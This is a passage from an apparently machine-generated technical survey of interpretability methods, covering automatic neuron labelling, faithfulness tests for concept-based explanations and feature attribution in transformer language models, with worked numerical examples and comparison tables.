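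Researchers can also keep the unit whole and give it several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for language models and reports that individual features encode very diverse sets of concepts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods which describe a neuron in a single pass do not reliably capture all its meanings.

### Labelling neurons automatically

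Large networks have too many units for people to inspect one by one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a way to label units automatically with CLIP. CLIP converts images and text into vectors, and the vectors for a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" point in similar directions.

SemanticLens first collects the images that activate a neuron most, typically 30, and uses CRP to crop each one to its relevant part. CLIP then converts the crops into vectors v₁, …, vₙ, and their average represents the neuron:

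ϑ = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

To find a label, the method compares ϑ with the vector t of every phrase on a list and computes

alignment = cos(ϑ, t) − cos(ϑ, t₀)

where cos is the cosine similarity and t₀ is the vector of an empty description, such as "an image of a close up of" with nothing after it. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog snout" and 0.22 with the empty description, its alignment with "dog snout" is 0.08. The neuron gets the label with the highest alignment, or none if even that one falls below a threshold.

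For a well-trained ResNet-50, this method assigned the label "dog" to 146 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer. It can also point to concepts missing from the list of labels. For some neurons that mattered for the class "ox", no label was a better match than the empty description. The examples for these neurons showed palm trees, a watermark and Indian people, which all tend to appear with oxen in the dataset.

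No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the network has not learned these breeds. This conclusion is less certain, because the network could encode a breed across several neurons, none of which matches it individually.

The labels are also limited by the examples they are based on. SemanticLens uses CRP to crop the images and to measure how much each neuron matters, but it selects the images by activation. It might therefore label a channel like 361 "thin white lines" rather than "text". Averaging the vectors reduces the influence of the background, but if a neuron detects both cats and cars, the average may lie between the two and match neither well.

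### Measuring how clear a neuron is

The same vectors can indicate whether a neuron is worth labelling at all. SemanticLens measures *clarity* as the average cosine similarity between pairs of examples. To measure *polysemanticity*, it divides the examples into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each and computes

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of cluster 1, sum of cluster 2)

If one cluster shows cats and the other cars, the cosine might be 0.2 and the score 0.8. If both show cats, the cosine might be 0.9 and the score 0.1.

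The researchers recruited more than 200 people online to judge examples from ImageNet, and the correlations between these judgements and the computed measures were above 0.74. When participants had to pick the odd concept out of three, the measures often did better than they did. The researchers note that online workers have a financial reason to hurry, so the results may understate what careful people can do.

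By these measures, convolutional ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers, and narrow networks had more polysemantic neurons. Penalising activations during training, so that fewer neurons were active at once, improved both measures. However, the scores describe only each neuron's top examples, so a second meaning that never reaches the top 30 images would not raise the polysemanticity score.

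### Are the labels right?

To test a label, the SemanticLens researchers had an image generator draw 40 pictures of each concept on the list and measured how strongly each set activated the neuron. If a(k) is the average activation for label k, the label's score is

φ = (a(k) − lowest a) / (highest a − lowest a)

The score uses the lowest and highest average activations among all the labels on the list. Suppose pictures of dogs, cats and cars give average activations of 10, 7 and 2. The label "dog" scores 1, "car" scores 0 and "cat" scores (7 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.625. So a wrong label can score well if it resembles the right one, and a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the labels are right.

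They compared SemanticLens with two other methods. INVERT matches a neuron's activations to labels that people gave to the images, and CLIP-Dissect matches them to labels from CLIP. These are the average scores for 200 neurons in the last layer of the same ResNet-50, with three lists of labels:

| Method | Parts and attributes of objects | Broden concepts | ImageNet class names |
|---|---|---|---|
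| SemanticLens | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| INVERT | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

All three methods are far better than chance, but none is best on every list. With the first two lists, the average label scores less than halfway from the worst available label to the best. On VGG-16, SemanticLens did worse than both other methods with Broden concepts (0.39, against 0.49 and 0.47) and with class names. The researchers suggest that VGG neurons are harder to interpret, which makes the average of a neuron's examples less informative.

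Labels for early layers are much weaker. In the first block of the ResNet-50, SemanticLens scored 0.53 with Broden concepts, while random labels scored 0.51. No label on the list made much difference to these neurons, so the scores are weak evidence of which one is right. The labels also depend on the model that produces them. Averaged over all lists and networks, SemanticLens scored 0.54 with one version of CLIP and 0.49 with another.

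This test measures only whether pictures of the concept activate the neuron, not what the network uses the neuron for.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that many neurons have no single correct description, because they have several meanings or detect graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. It therefore recommends measuring how well a description matches the neuron's behaviour rather than how closely the description matches a reference text.

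People can also judge the labels directly, but this is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) introduced techniques that cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720 without sacrificing accuracy. The study compared five of the best methods for labelling neurons in vision models. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, performed best by a sizeable margin. This fits the evidence that a single label is often not enough to describe a neuron.

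Newer methods try to improve the labels by testing them or by adding comparisons. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to refine a neuron's label over several rounds. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether models that process both images and text produce better labels when they are also given contrasting examples. Such examples could help label a neuron that responds to dogs' snouts, which might be labeled "dog" based on its top images alone.

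Refinement doesn't solve the problem of neurons with several meanings. *LINE* acknowledges that its method may improve the score for such a polysemantic neuron by pursuing only one meaning. The method also needs a language model and an image generator that can handle the concept, and these may not exist for medical or satellite images.

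## Which scores reflect the model's computation

An explanation can point to the right part of a photograph and label the concept sensibly but still give it the wrong score. Researchers call a score *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the output. We can check this by hand for a weighted sum of four concepts, but nobody knows the correct scores for a layer of a ResNet-50, so researchers test them indirectly. Most tests remove concepts and measure how the output changes. Researchers can instead check whether a person could work out the output from the explanation, or build a network whose scores are exact from the start.

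### Deleting and inserting concepts

Fel and colleagues adapted the three tests in their optimality theorems from earlier work on heat maps. *Concept deletion* removes the concepts in order of their score, so the output should fall quickly if the scores are right. *Concept insertion* restores them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The correlation test is called *C-μFidelity*:

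C-μFidelity = correlation of Σ sᵢ with γ(u) − γ(u without S)

Here S is a random set of concepts that we remove, sᵢ is the score of concept i in that set, and γ turns the concept amounts u into the output.

We can try all three on the dog beside the pond from an earlier section, whose logit of 8 consists of contributions from fur (6), eye (4), grass (0) and water (−2). The table gives the average height of the deletion and insertion curves, and the correlation over all pairs of concepts:

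| Score | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | C-μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1.2 | 6.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.73 |
| Total Sobol index | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.90 |

Contributions have the best result in every column, as the optimality theorems guarantee for the last hidden layer. The other two scores tie on deletion, although the gradient ranks the eye incorrectly and the Sobol index ranks water incorrectly. C-μFidelity can also be high for imperfect scores. The TCAV scores (1, 1, 0 and 0) reach 0.95, although they are the same for fur and eye, and the same for grass and water.

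The creators of CRAFT used deletion and insertion curves to argue that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV does. Such results are hard to compare across papers because nearly every new method came with its own test. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, list the differences, which include these:

| Method | What the test removes | What replaces it | What the test measures |
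|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | A computer-generated filling | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | A mask that the network largely ignores | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Concept amounts | Zero | The logit of the class |

### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness properly. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept. Setting a concept to zero should remove it completely and leave every other concept unchanged, but it often does neither.

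For the St Bernard with activations of (5, 4, 7), the grass direction (1, 0, 1) and the muzzle direction (0, 2, 1) overlap. If we set the amount of grass to zero and rebuild the activations, we get (0, 4, 2), which still has a component along the grass direction. If we instead subtract everything that lies along the grass direction, we also remove part of the muzzle. Both procedures delete "grass", but they can lead to different scores. A more accurate approach averages the output over plausible values of the concept, but this requires a model of how all the activations vary together and a lot of computation.

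The second objection is that the altered activations may be unlike any that occur in practice. A highly nonlinear network can respond unpredictably to such activations, so a large fall in the output may be due to their strangeness rather than to the missing concept. People can also exploit this. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2020 attack in which Slack and colleagues changed a model's behavior on unnatural inputs. Explanations that used such inputs then no longer revealed an undesirable feature that the model still relied on for ordinary inputs.

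This second objection is strong for tests that delete pixels, because the altered image passes through the whole network. It is weaker for concepts in the last hidden layer, because the logit is usually a weighted sum of that layer's activations, with the same weights for unusual activations as for ordinary ones. Deletion is therefore least reliable in earlier layers, where the theorems don't determine which scores are best and a test would be most useful.

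### Regenerating the input without the concept

One response to both objections is to generate a new input that lacks the concept but otherwise looks normal. CaCE, from the section on changing concepts, did this for images. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) applies the idea to networks that score surveillance footage for unusual events. These detectors usually take features from another network as input, in this case CLIP, so the researchers generate new features instead of new video.

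Their method has four steps:

1. A model that processes images and text describes each training video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. A smaller network learns to predict this graph from the video's features.
2. A *diffusion model*, which generates data by gradually removing noise, learns to reconstruct the features from a noisy copy and the graph.
3. The researchers hide part of the graph and generate the features again.
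4. They compare the detector's score for these features with its score for features generated from the full graph.

Both sets of features in the last step are reconstructions, so the comparison excludes the general effect of replacing real features with reconstructed ones.

The researchers audited six detectors without changing them. Hiding the chains of events that led to an outcome changed every detector's score far more than hiding the same number of random items, although both changes moved the features by about the same distance. It is therefore unlikely that the detectors were simply reacting to altered input. For most detectors, replacing the contents of the scene with incorrect ones caused the largest drop.

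The audit still depends on how the researchers trained their tools. They trained the graph encoder to move its encoding away from the original when the outcome chains are hidden. Without this objective, hiding the outcome chains had no more effect than hiding random items. When they gave the diffusion model a similar objective, the scores followed the size of the change in the features rather than its meaning. They also trained the encoding to stay the same when background events are hidden, so the near-zero effect of hiding these events is not evidence about the detectors.

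D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore interpret a change in the score as dependence on the content the graph controls, and warn against treating it as the effect of removing a concept. Regeneration removes the need to ask whether zero means "absent", but the generator may have changed other things too.

### Working out the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the input alone. It treats an explanation as a recipe and asks how closely the recipe reproduces the network's output. The recipe for the logit of class i is

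ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance for the class. Their argument is that this *surrogate* stands for the calculation a person has to do when connecting an explanation to a prediction, so it should be as simple as possible. It should also use everything in the explanation, including the importance scores, and it should reproduce the outputs for all classes.

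SURF was compared with two earlier tests. The test for ICE rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and runs the rest of the network on them. The test for ConceptSHAP, the completeness score η from an earlier section, does the same but trains a small network to rebuild the activations. Neither test uses the importance scores, so arbitrary scores would pass, and both evaluate the result on only one class per image.

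SURF reports two errors, and lower is better for both. One is the average difference between the real and reconstructed logits over all classes. The other converts the logits to probabilities and computes

error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where pᵢ is now the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the surrogate's. This is the share of the total probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes. It is 0 for a perfect explanation and can't exceed 1.

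To check the tests themselves, the researchers built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 classes. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, whose direction is the class's own weight vector and whose importance is the length of that vector. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions too. A sound test should give a worse result each time. These are the probability errors, averaged over ten runs:

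| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ICE's test | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

ICE's test didn't detect the random importances. ConceptSHAP's test gave the meaningless directions far higher scores than the perfect ones. The surrogate in ConceptSHAP's test has about a million trainable parameters, so the test's result may depend more on what the surrogate learns than on the concepts it receives.

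A surrogate can also have high accuracy despite large errors in its probabilities. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the network's predicted class for 97.5% of the images, but it assigned most of the probability to the wrong classes.

### Seven methods under SURF

The researchers then tested seven extraction methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error (lower is better) | Same predicted class (higher is better) |
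|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% |

CDISCO finds directions with a method related to PCA and scores them with gradients. The errors of CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT are about as high as, or higher than, the error of the random explanation in the previous table.

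The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on VGG11 and InceptionV3, two other image classifiers, although its probability error on VGG11 was 0.57. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, such as whether someone wears glasses, MCD's surrogate was right for 96.6% of the attributes and the sparse autoencoder's for 81.9%. CRAFT's was right for 19.6%, worse than guessing.

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. Most of the methods extract each class's concepts only from images of that class, but SURF applies the concepts for "lemon" to photographs of dogs as well. Most also don't try to reproduce the logits. MCD does, but it needs its complement, the part of the activation space that no concept covers. The researchers set the complement to zero because nobody can interpret it. In the example from the section on agreement, where grass, muzzle and complement contributed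 0, 6 and 3 points, this would lower the reconstructed logit from 9 to 6.

Using more concepts didn't always help. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved as the number of concepts grew, or got worse on at least one of the two errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, so the advantage it showed in its creators' deletion tests doesn't always hold.

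### What SURF assumes

SURF multiplies each importance score by the amount of the concept, so it suits only scores that work as weights. The dog beside the pond has amounts of 6, 1, 3 and 1 for fur, eye, grass and water. With the gradients as scores, the surrogate reproduces the logit of 8 exactly. With the contributions as scores, it gives

6 × 6 + 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 38

because a contribution already includes the amount, which now counts twice. Someone who simply added up the contributions would get the correct answer of 8. So SURF prefers gradients and the deletion tests prefer contributions, although both describe the same weighted sum correctly. SURF also expects one importance per class, while a contribution belongs to a single image.

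Scale causes a similar problem. ICE uses TCAV scores and CRAFT uses Sobol indices, and neither is in the same units as the logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 8 and the other 100 classes have 0, which gives the correct class a probability of 97%. If a surrogate shrinks every logit to a tenth of its size, that probability falls to 2%, even though the logits keep their order and relative sizes. Part of CRAFT's error may come from scale alone. Multiplying all of a method's scores by one fitted constant before the test would show how much.

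A Sobol index measures a share of the output's variation. Kumar and Ahuja could correctly reply that a person can't calculate the logit from a Sobol index of 0.6 either. This is a good reason not to present such scores as weights, but it doesn't make the index a wrong measurement of that share.

The requirement to reproduce every class's logit is also debatable. It suits someone who wants a complete account of the classifier, but an error in the logit for "lemon" matters little to someone who only wants to know why a photograph was labelled "St Bernard".

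A more basic limitation is that SURF compares outputs only on natural images. Suppose a network computes its logit from the muzzle alone, and every dog in the test set has a coat value equal to its muzzle value. An explanation that attributes the logit to the coat would reproduce every logit and get a perfect score, although the network doesn't use the coat. Removing the coat would expose the mistake. Deletion can distinguish a concept the network uses from one that merely accompanies it, but it has to create unusual activations to do so. SURF can't make this distinction because it avoids such activations.

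Finally, SURF applies only to the last hidden layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, because a weighted sum can't generally reproduce the nonlinear steps that follow earlier layers. In the last layer, we can already read the correct weights directly from the network. The perfect explanation in their check consists of these weights, but a person can't learn from them what the network recognises. They therefore recommend pairing SURF with a test of whether people understand the concepts.

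### Extracting concepts that preserve the predictions

If extracted concepts lose information that the network needs, no importance score can restore it. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the extraction step. NMF extracts concepts that reconstruct the activations, but a small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the prediction. For example, an error of 0.1 in an activation with a weight of 50 changes the logit by 5, while an error of 3 in an activation with a weight of zero has no effect.

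FACE adds a second term to the NMF objective:

minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(g(A) ‖ g(UVᵀ)), with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

The *KL divergence* measures how much the network's class probabilities change when we replace the real activations A with the reconstruction UVᵀ, and it is zero if they don't change. The number λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most √(2 × KL). For a KL divergence of 0.22, that is 0.66, so at most a third of the probability moves to other classes.

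The researchers started with images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with reconstructions. For the class "train", CRAFT's reconstructions kept the right prediction for only 40% of the images. FACE's kept it for all the images in every class tested. These are the results for ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class:

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) |
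|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| CRAFT | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| FACE | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

A higher deletion score is better here because Bhusal and colleagues report the area above the accuracy curve. FACE has the worst reconstruction and the best predictions, which supports including the extra term. Its KL divergence is only slightly lower than CRAFT's on this network, but on MobileNetV2 it is 0.22, compared with CRAFT's 0.40.

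This comparison evaluates ways of extracting concepts. It doesn't show which importance score is best, because Sobol indices ranked the concepts. Even for comparing extraction methods, the deletion score is flawed because it rewards methods that concentrate importance in a few concepts. If a method put everything typical of rabbits into one concept, the model would lose all its accuracy at the first deletion step, and the method would score almost perfectly without explaining anything. FACE's importance scores were more concentrated than CRAFT's, which Bhusal and colleagues count as an advantage because it makes explanations simpler.

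A small value of λ improved insertion and deletion scores on all three datasets, but very large values made both much worse on the two datasets with many classes.

For the class "gray hair" in a network trained on faces, CRAFT's top concept showed hair, ICE's showed foreheads and FACE's showed other facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. The evidence is weak because the three methods divided the same activations in different ways. Changing the hair colour in the photographs would test the conclusion more directly.

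### Building exact contributions into the network

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid estimating contributions by changing the network itself. Their design has two parts.

The first is a sparse autoencoder inside the network, which converts a layer's activations into concepts and back. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so anything the concepts leave out can't affect the prediction. In an ordinary network, that missing information makes the explanation inaccurate, but here it lowers prediction accuracy instead, by less than 3% on ImageNet.

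The second part is a type of layer called *B-cos*. It has no biases, and each unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where w is a weight vector of length 1, x is the input to the unit and B is a fixed number. The second factor is close to 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and close to 0 if it is nearly perpendicular to them.

For example, if B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4), the two vectors point in the same direction, so the second factor is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. For any input, we can treat the second factor as a constant, which makes the unit a weighted sum. A stack of such units is also a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the image. The logit therefore exactly equals the sum of the concepts' contributions, even for concepts in early layers.

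These contributions are exact in the sense that they add up, but they don't give the effect of removing a concept. In the example, the second input contributes 3.2. If we set it to zero, the first factor falls to 1.8 and the second to 0.6, so the output falls by 3.92, from 5 to 1.08.

In one example, the network mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball. Because all classes share the same concepts, the researchers could compare how much each concept contributed to the two logits. Concepts for balls, sports shirts and limbs contributed to both, which helps explain the mistake.

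The researchers compared the contributions with two other scores for the same concepts, gradient-based saliency and Sobol indices, using 400 images from 50 ImageNet classes. They deleted concepts in order of each score and recorded the logit and the accuracy. A steeper drop indicates a better score. The contributions produced the steepest drops on both a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, with the biggest advantage in earlier layers.

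This is a better comparison of scores than FACE's, because the concepts are identical. But three details favour the contributions:

- Deletion puts a plain gradient at a disadvantage, as it did for the dog.
- The Sobol indices were probably imprecise. The layers had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and even a rough estimate took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. The researchers could afford only 4 sets of samples, where CRAFT uses 32.
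- A few concepts in the early layers were active in every image. Deleting them made the accuracy collapse, perhaps because the network had never met activations without them, which is Kumar and Ahuja's second objection.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues repeated the test for the early layers without deleting the concepts that were always active. The collapse disappeared, but the contributions still did best, which makes the result more convincing. However, it applies only to networks built this way, so someone who has to explain an existing network can't use these contributions without replacing the network.

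### Relevance and importance on the same concepts

None of these comparisons directly tests Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) against importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark doesn't include it, and Bhusal and colleagues mention it only as related work. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues include CRP when they measure how consistent concepts are across images, but not when they delete concepts.

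The removal test by Dreyer and colleagues, described in the section on relevance, comes closer. On the same VGG-16 channels, relevance did somewhat better than presence, but only about as well as gradient times activation, a simple contribution that needs no propagation rule. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because the ε rule gives almost the same scores as gradient times activation in a network like VGG-16.

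FaCT's deletion test also provides indirect evidence. In a B-cos unit, the second factor applies the same multiplier to what each input adds to the sum, so it doesn't change the shares LRP-0 uses to divide relevance. In the example with an output of 5, LRP-0 would assign relevances of 1.8 and 3.2, the same as FaCT's contributions. The two methods also give identical scores for a stack of such units. The steep drops in FaCT's test, including those for early layers, are therefore also results for LRP-0 relevance, at least in the parts of the network made of these units.

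This equivalence is an inference from the formulas, and it doesn't hold for ordinary networks. Their biases can absorb relevance, as in the zebra example, and analysts usually replace LRP-0 with other rules in the convolutional layers.

A direct comparison in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier would add little, because LRP-0 relevance equals the contribution there and the theorems already predict the result. A more informative experiment would extract one set of concepts from an earlier layer and score them with integrated gradients, occlusion, well-estimated Sobol indices and CRP under several rules. Researchers could then replace each concept's values with values from other real images instead of zero, which would reduce the risk that the network is reacting to unfamiliar activations.

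## The distinction in transformers and language models

Nearly all the results so far come from convolutional networks, where a concept is a channel or a direction in a layer. Language models use a different architecture, the *transformer*, and their concepts are usually directions learned by sparse autoencoders, called *features*. A feature's presence, its contribution and the effect of changing it are still different quantities, but they are harder to calculate because transformers multiply activations by one another, which the basic LRP rule can't handle, and because the features never reconstruct a layer exactly.

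### How attention works

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. At each position, it keeps a list of activations called the *residual stream*. Every layer adds the outputs of two components to this stream. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is much like the dense layers of an image classifier and processes each position separately. *Attention* moves information between positions.

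To do this, attention gives every available position a score x, converts the scores into weights s that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of vectors called *values*, V:

sⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ),  O = Σⱼ sⱼVⱼ

The conversion is called *softmax*. Each score is the product of a *query* computed at the current position and a *key* computed at the other position.

Suppose a model is completing "The ice bear lives in the" and uses only two earlier words, "bear" and "lives". Their scores are 1.39 and 0, which softmax converts into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If their values are 5 and −5, the output is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

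### Relevance through softmax and products

The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides relevance among the terms of a sum and assumes that the weights are fixed after training. Attention weights depend on the input, so when an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, both should get some of the relevance. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would give 4 to both, for a total of 8, when the product is only 4.

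*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) derives rules for these steps. Suppose the output in the example has a relevance of 3. The basic rule assigns 4 to the "bear" term and −1 to the "lives" term. Each term's relevance is then split equally between its two factors, and each factor's share equals its Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The weight and the value for "bear" get 2 each, and those for "lives" get −0.5 each.

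The relevance of the weights then passes back through softmax to the scores:

R(xⱼ) = xⱼ × (R(sⱼ) − sⱼ Σₖ R(sₖ))

The score for "bear" receives a relevance of 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.11. The score for "lives" is 0, so it receives none. The weights had a total relevance of 1.5, so 0.39 is left over. The rule assigns this remainder to a bias, because softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero.

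Transformers also rescale the activations to a standard size at several points. Doubling every activation hardly changes the rescaled values, so gradient times activation would assign the activations almost no relevance in total. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the divisor in this rescaling as a constant, and AttnLRP does the same. Ali and colleagues also treated the attention weights as constants, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early implementation by Ali and colleagues also skipped the MLPs.

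Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules by replacing parts of the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The score is the gap between the two resulting curves, so higher is better:

| Method | LLaMA 2-7B, next word on Wikipedia | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 6.19 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 7.85 | 6.06 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 9.79 | 2.60 |
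| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The softmax rule made a clear difference in the language model but hardly any in the vision transformer, where the rule for ordinary linear layers mattered far more. With the ε rule instead of the γ rule in those layers, the version with constant attention weights scored only 2.53.

This test covers pieces of the input rather than concepts. For concepts, the paper includes a case study of Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed the ice bear sentence with "Arctic". One highly relevant neuron responded to sentences about cold weather. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model's completion changed to "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron shows what it can do, which may differ from what it contributed to "Arctic". Because the researchers made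 both changes at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the cold-weather neuron.

### Scoring a learned feature

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the distinction between presence and effect to features. They write a model's activations at one point as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where fᵢ is the amount of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part that the features fail to reconstruct.

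The amount fᵢ measures presence. To measure the effect of changing a feature, Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They run the model on one prompt but give the feature the value it has on the other, then record the change in

log P("are") − log P("is")

This is *activation patching*. Testing every feature this way would be slow, because their autoencoders have 64 features for each activation in the layer. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

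effect ≈ (new value − old value) × gradient

If there is no second prompt, the new value is zero, so the estimated effect of removing a feature is its gradient-times-activation contribution with the sign reversed.

In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the estimates were accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten steps were much more accurate there, so the researchers used them instead.

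They then kept the features and error terms with the largest estimated effects, and the connections between them, and called the result a *sparse feature circuit*. To test a circuit, they set every component outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of this preference on average, whereas about 1,500 neurons preserved only half.

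The most closely examined circuit handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". It seems to detect whether the subject is singular and carry that information past the words in between. But it preserved only 21% of the preference, so the readable account of the mechanism leaves out most of what the model does.

### An active feature that hardly matters

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They removed each of two features in turn:

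| | Feature 102779 | Feature 99439 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, combined over all positions | 97.0 | 24.2 |
| Probability of "Turkish" after removal | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Change predicted from the gradient | 0.012 | 0.224 |
| Measured change | 0.015 | 0.201 |

The last two rows give the change in the log-probability, in standard deviations. Feature 102779 is four times as active as the other feature, yet removing it barely changes the prediction. Removing the other feature has a much larger effect because the output is roughly 75 times as sensitive to each unit of its activation. "Turkish" becomes more likely without that feature, so the feature counts against the answer, which cannot be seen from its activation alone.

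A statistical method that ranks features by how their activations vary with the model's output placed feature 102779 first among 39 candidates and feature 99439 23rd. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results and required it to favour the gradient-based choice of features, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Their wider tests covered four language models. When a single feature was removed, the gradient estimate had the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a linear probe. One reason is that the probe read only the last position in the text. It therefore predicted no change for features active elsewhere, which the researchers counted as an error.

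The estimated sizes were less reliable. They correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only at about 0.6 on the two Gemma models. The sum of the estimates for several features may also differ from the effect of removing them together. For "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the gradients predicted that removing one set of ten features would raise the log-probability of "Italian" by 0.316 standard deviations, but removing them lowered it by 0.066.

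Activation is still a reasonable guide to how much removing a feature changes the output overall. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 removals of features from one layer of Pythia-410M. A feature's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with how much its removal changed the model's probabilities for all tokens. The gradient estimate had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on one selected token. However, high activation doesn't show whether a feature supported the token we want to explain.

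### Contributions from one feature to another

Features also affect other features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced *attribution graphs* to show these effects for a single prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a sparse dictionary trained to approximate their outputs. The graph contains the direct effect of each active feature, error term and input token on later features and on the logits. The library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for openly available models.

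If we treat the attention weights and the rescaling as constants, the input to each feature is a weighted sum, so the calculation is simple. For example, suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature adds 2 to a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature adds 3, and an error term subtracts 1, so "say Austin" has an activation of 4.

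If "say Austin" contributes 8 to the logit for "Austin", then (2/4) × 8 = 4 of those points come through "Texas". This product is the LRP message from the section on relevance, so an attribution graph is closely related to CRP's concept composition graph. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to score connections between neurons.

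The graph treats the attention weights as constants, so it can't show why the model attended to "Dallas." Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing the model's steps.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) identifies another problem, which affects autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If removing an earlier feature lowers the second feature's score to 2.8, that feature drops out. Its amount falls from 3.0 to 0, and the third feature's amount rises from 0 to 2.9. An attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only a drop from 3.0 to 2.8.

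Such swaps were the norm in five pairs of public autoencoders for small Pythia models, where removing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's *margin graph* selects the features again after adding the predicted changes to their scores. On one pair, this reduced the typical error in the predicted feature amounts from 74% to 12% of the true change.

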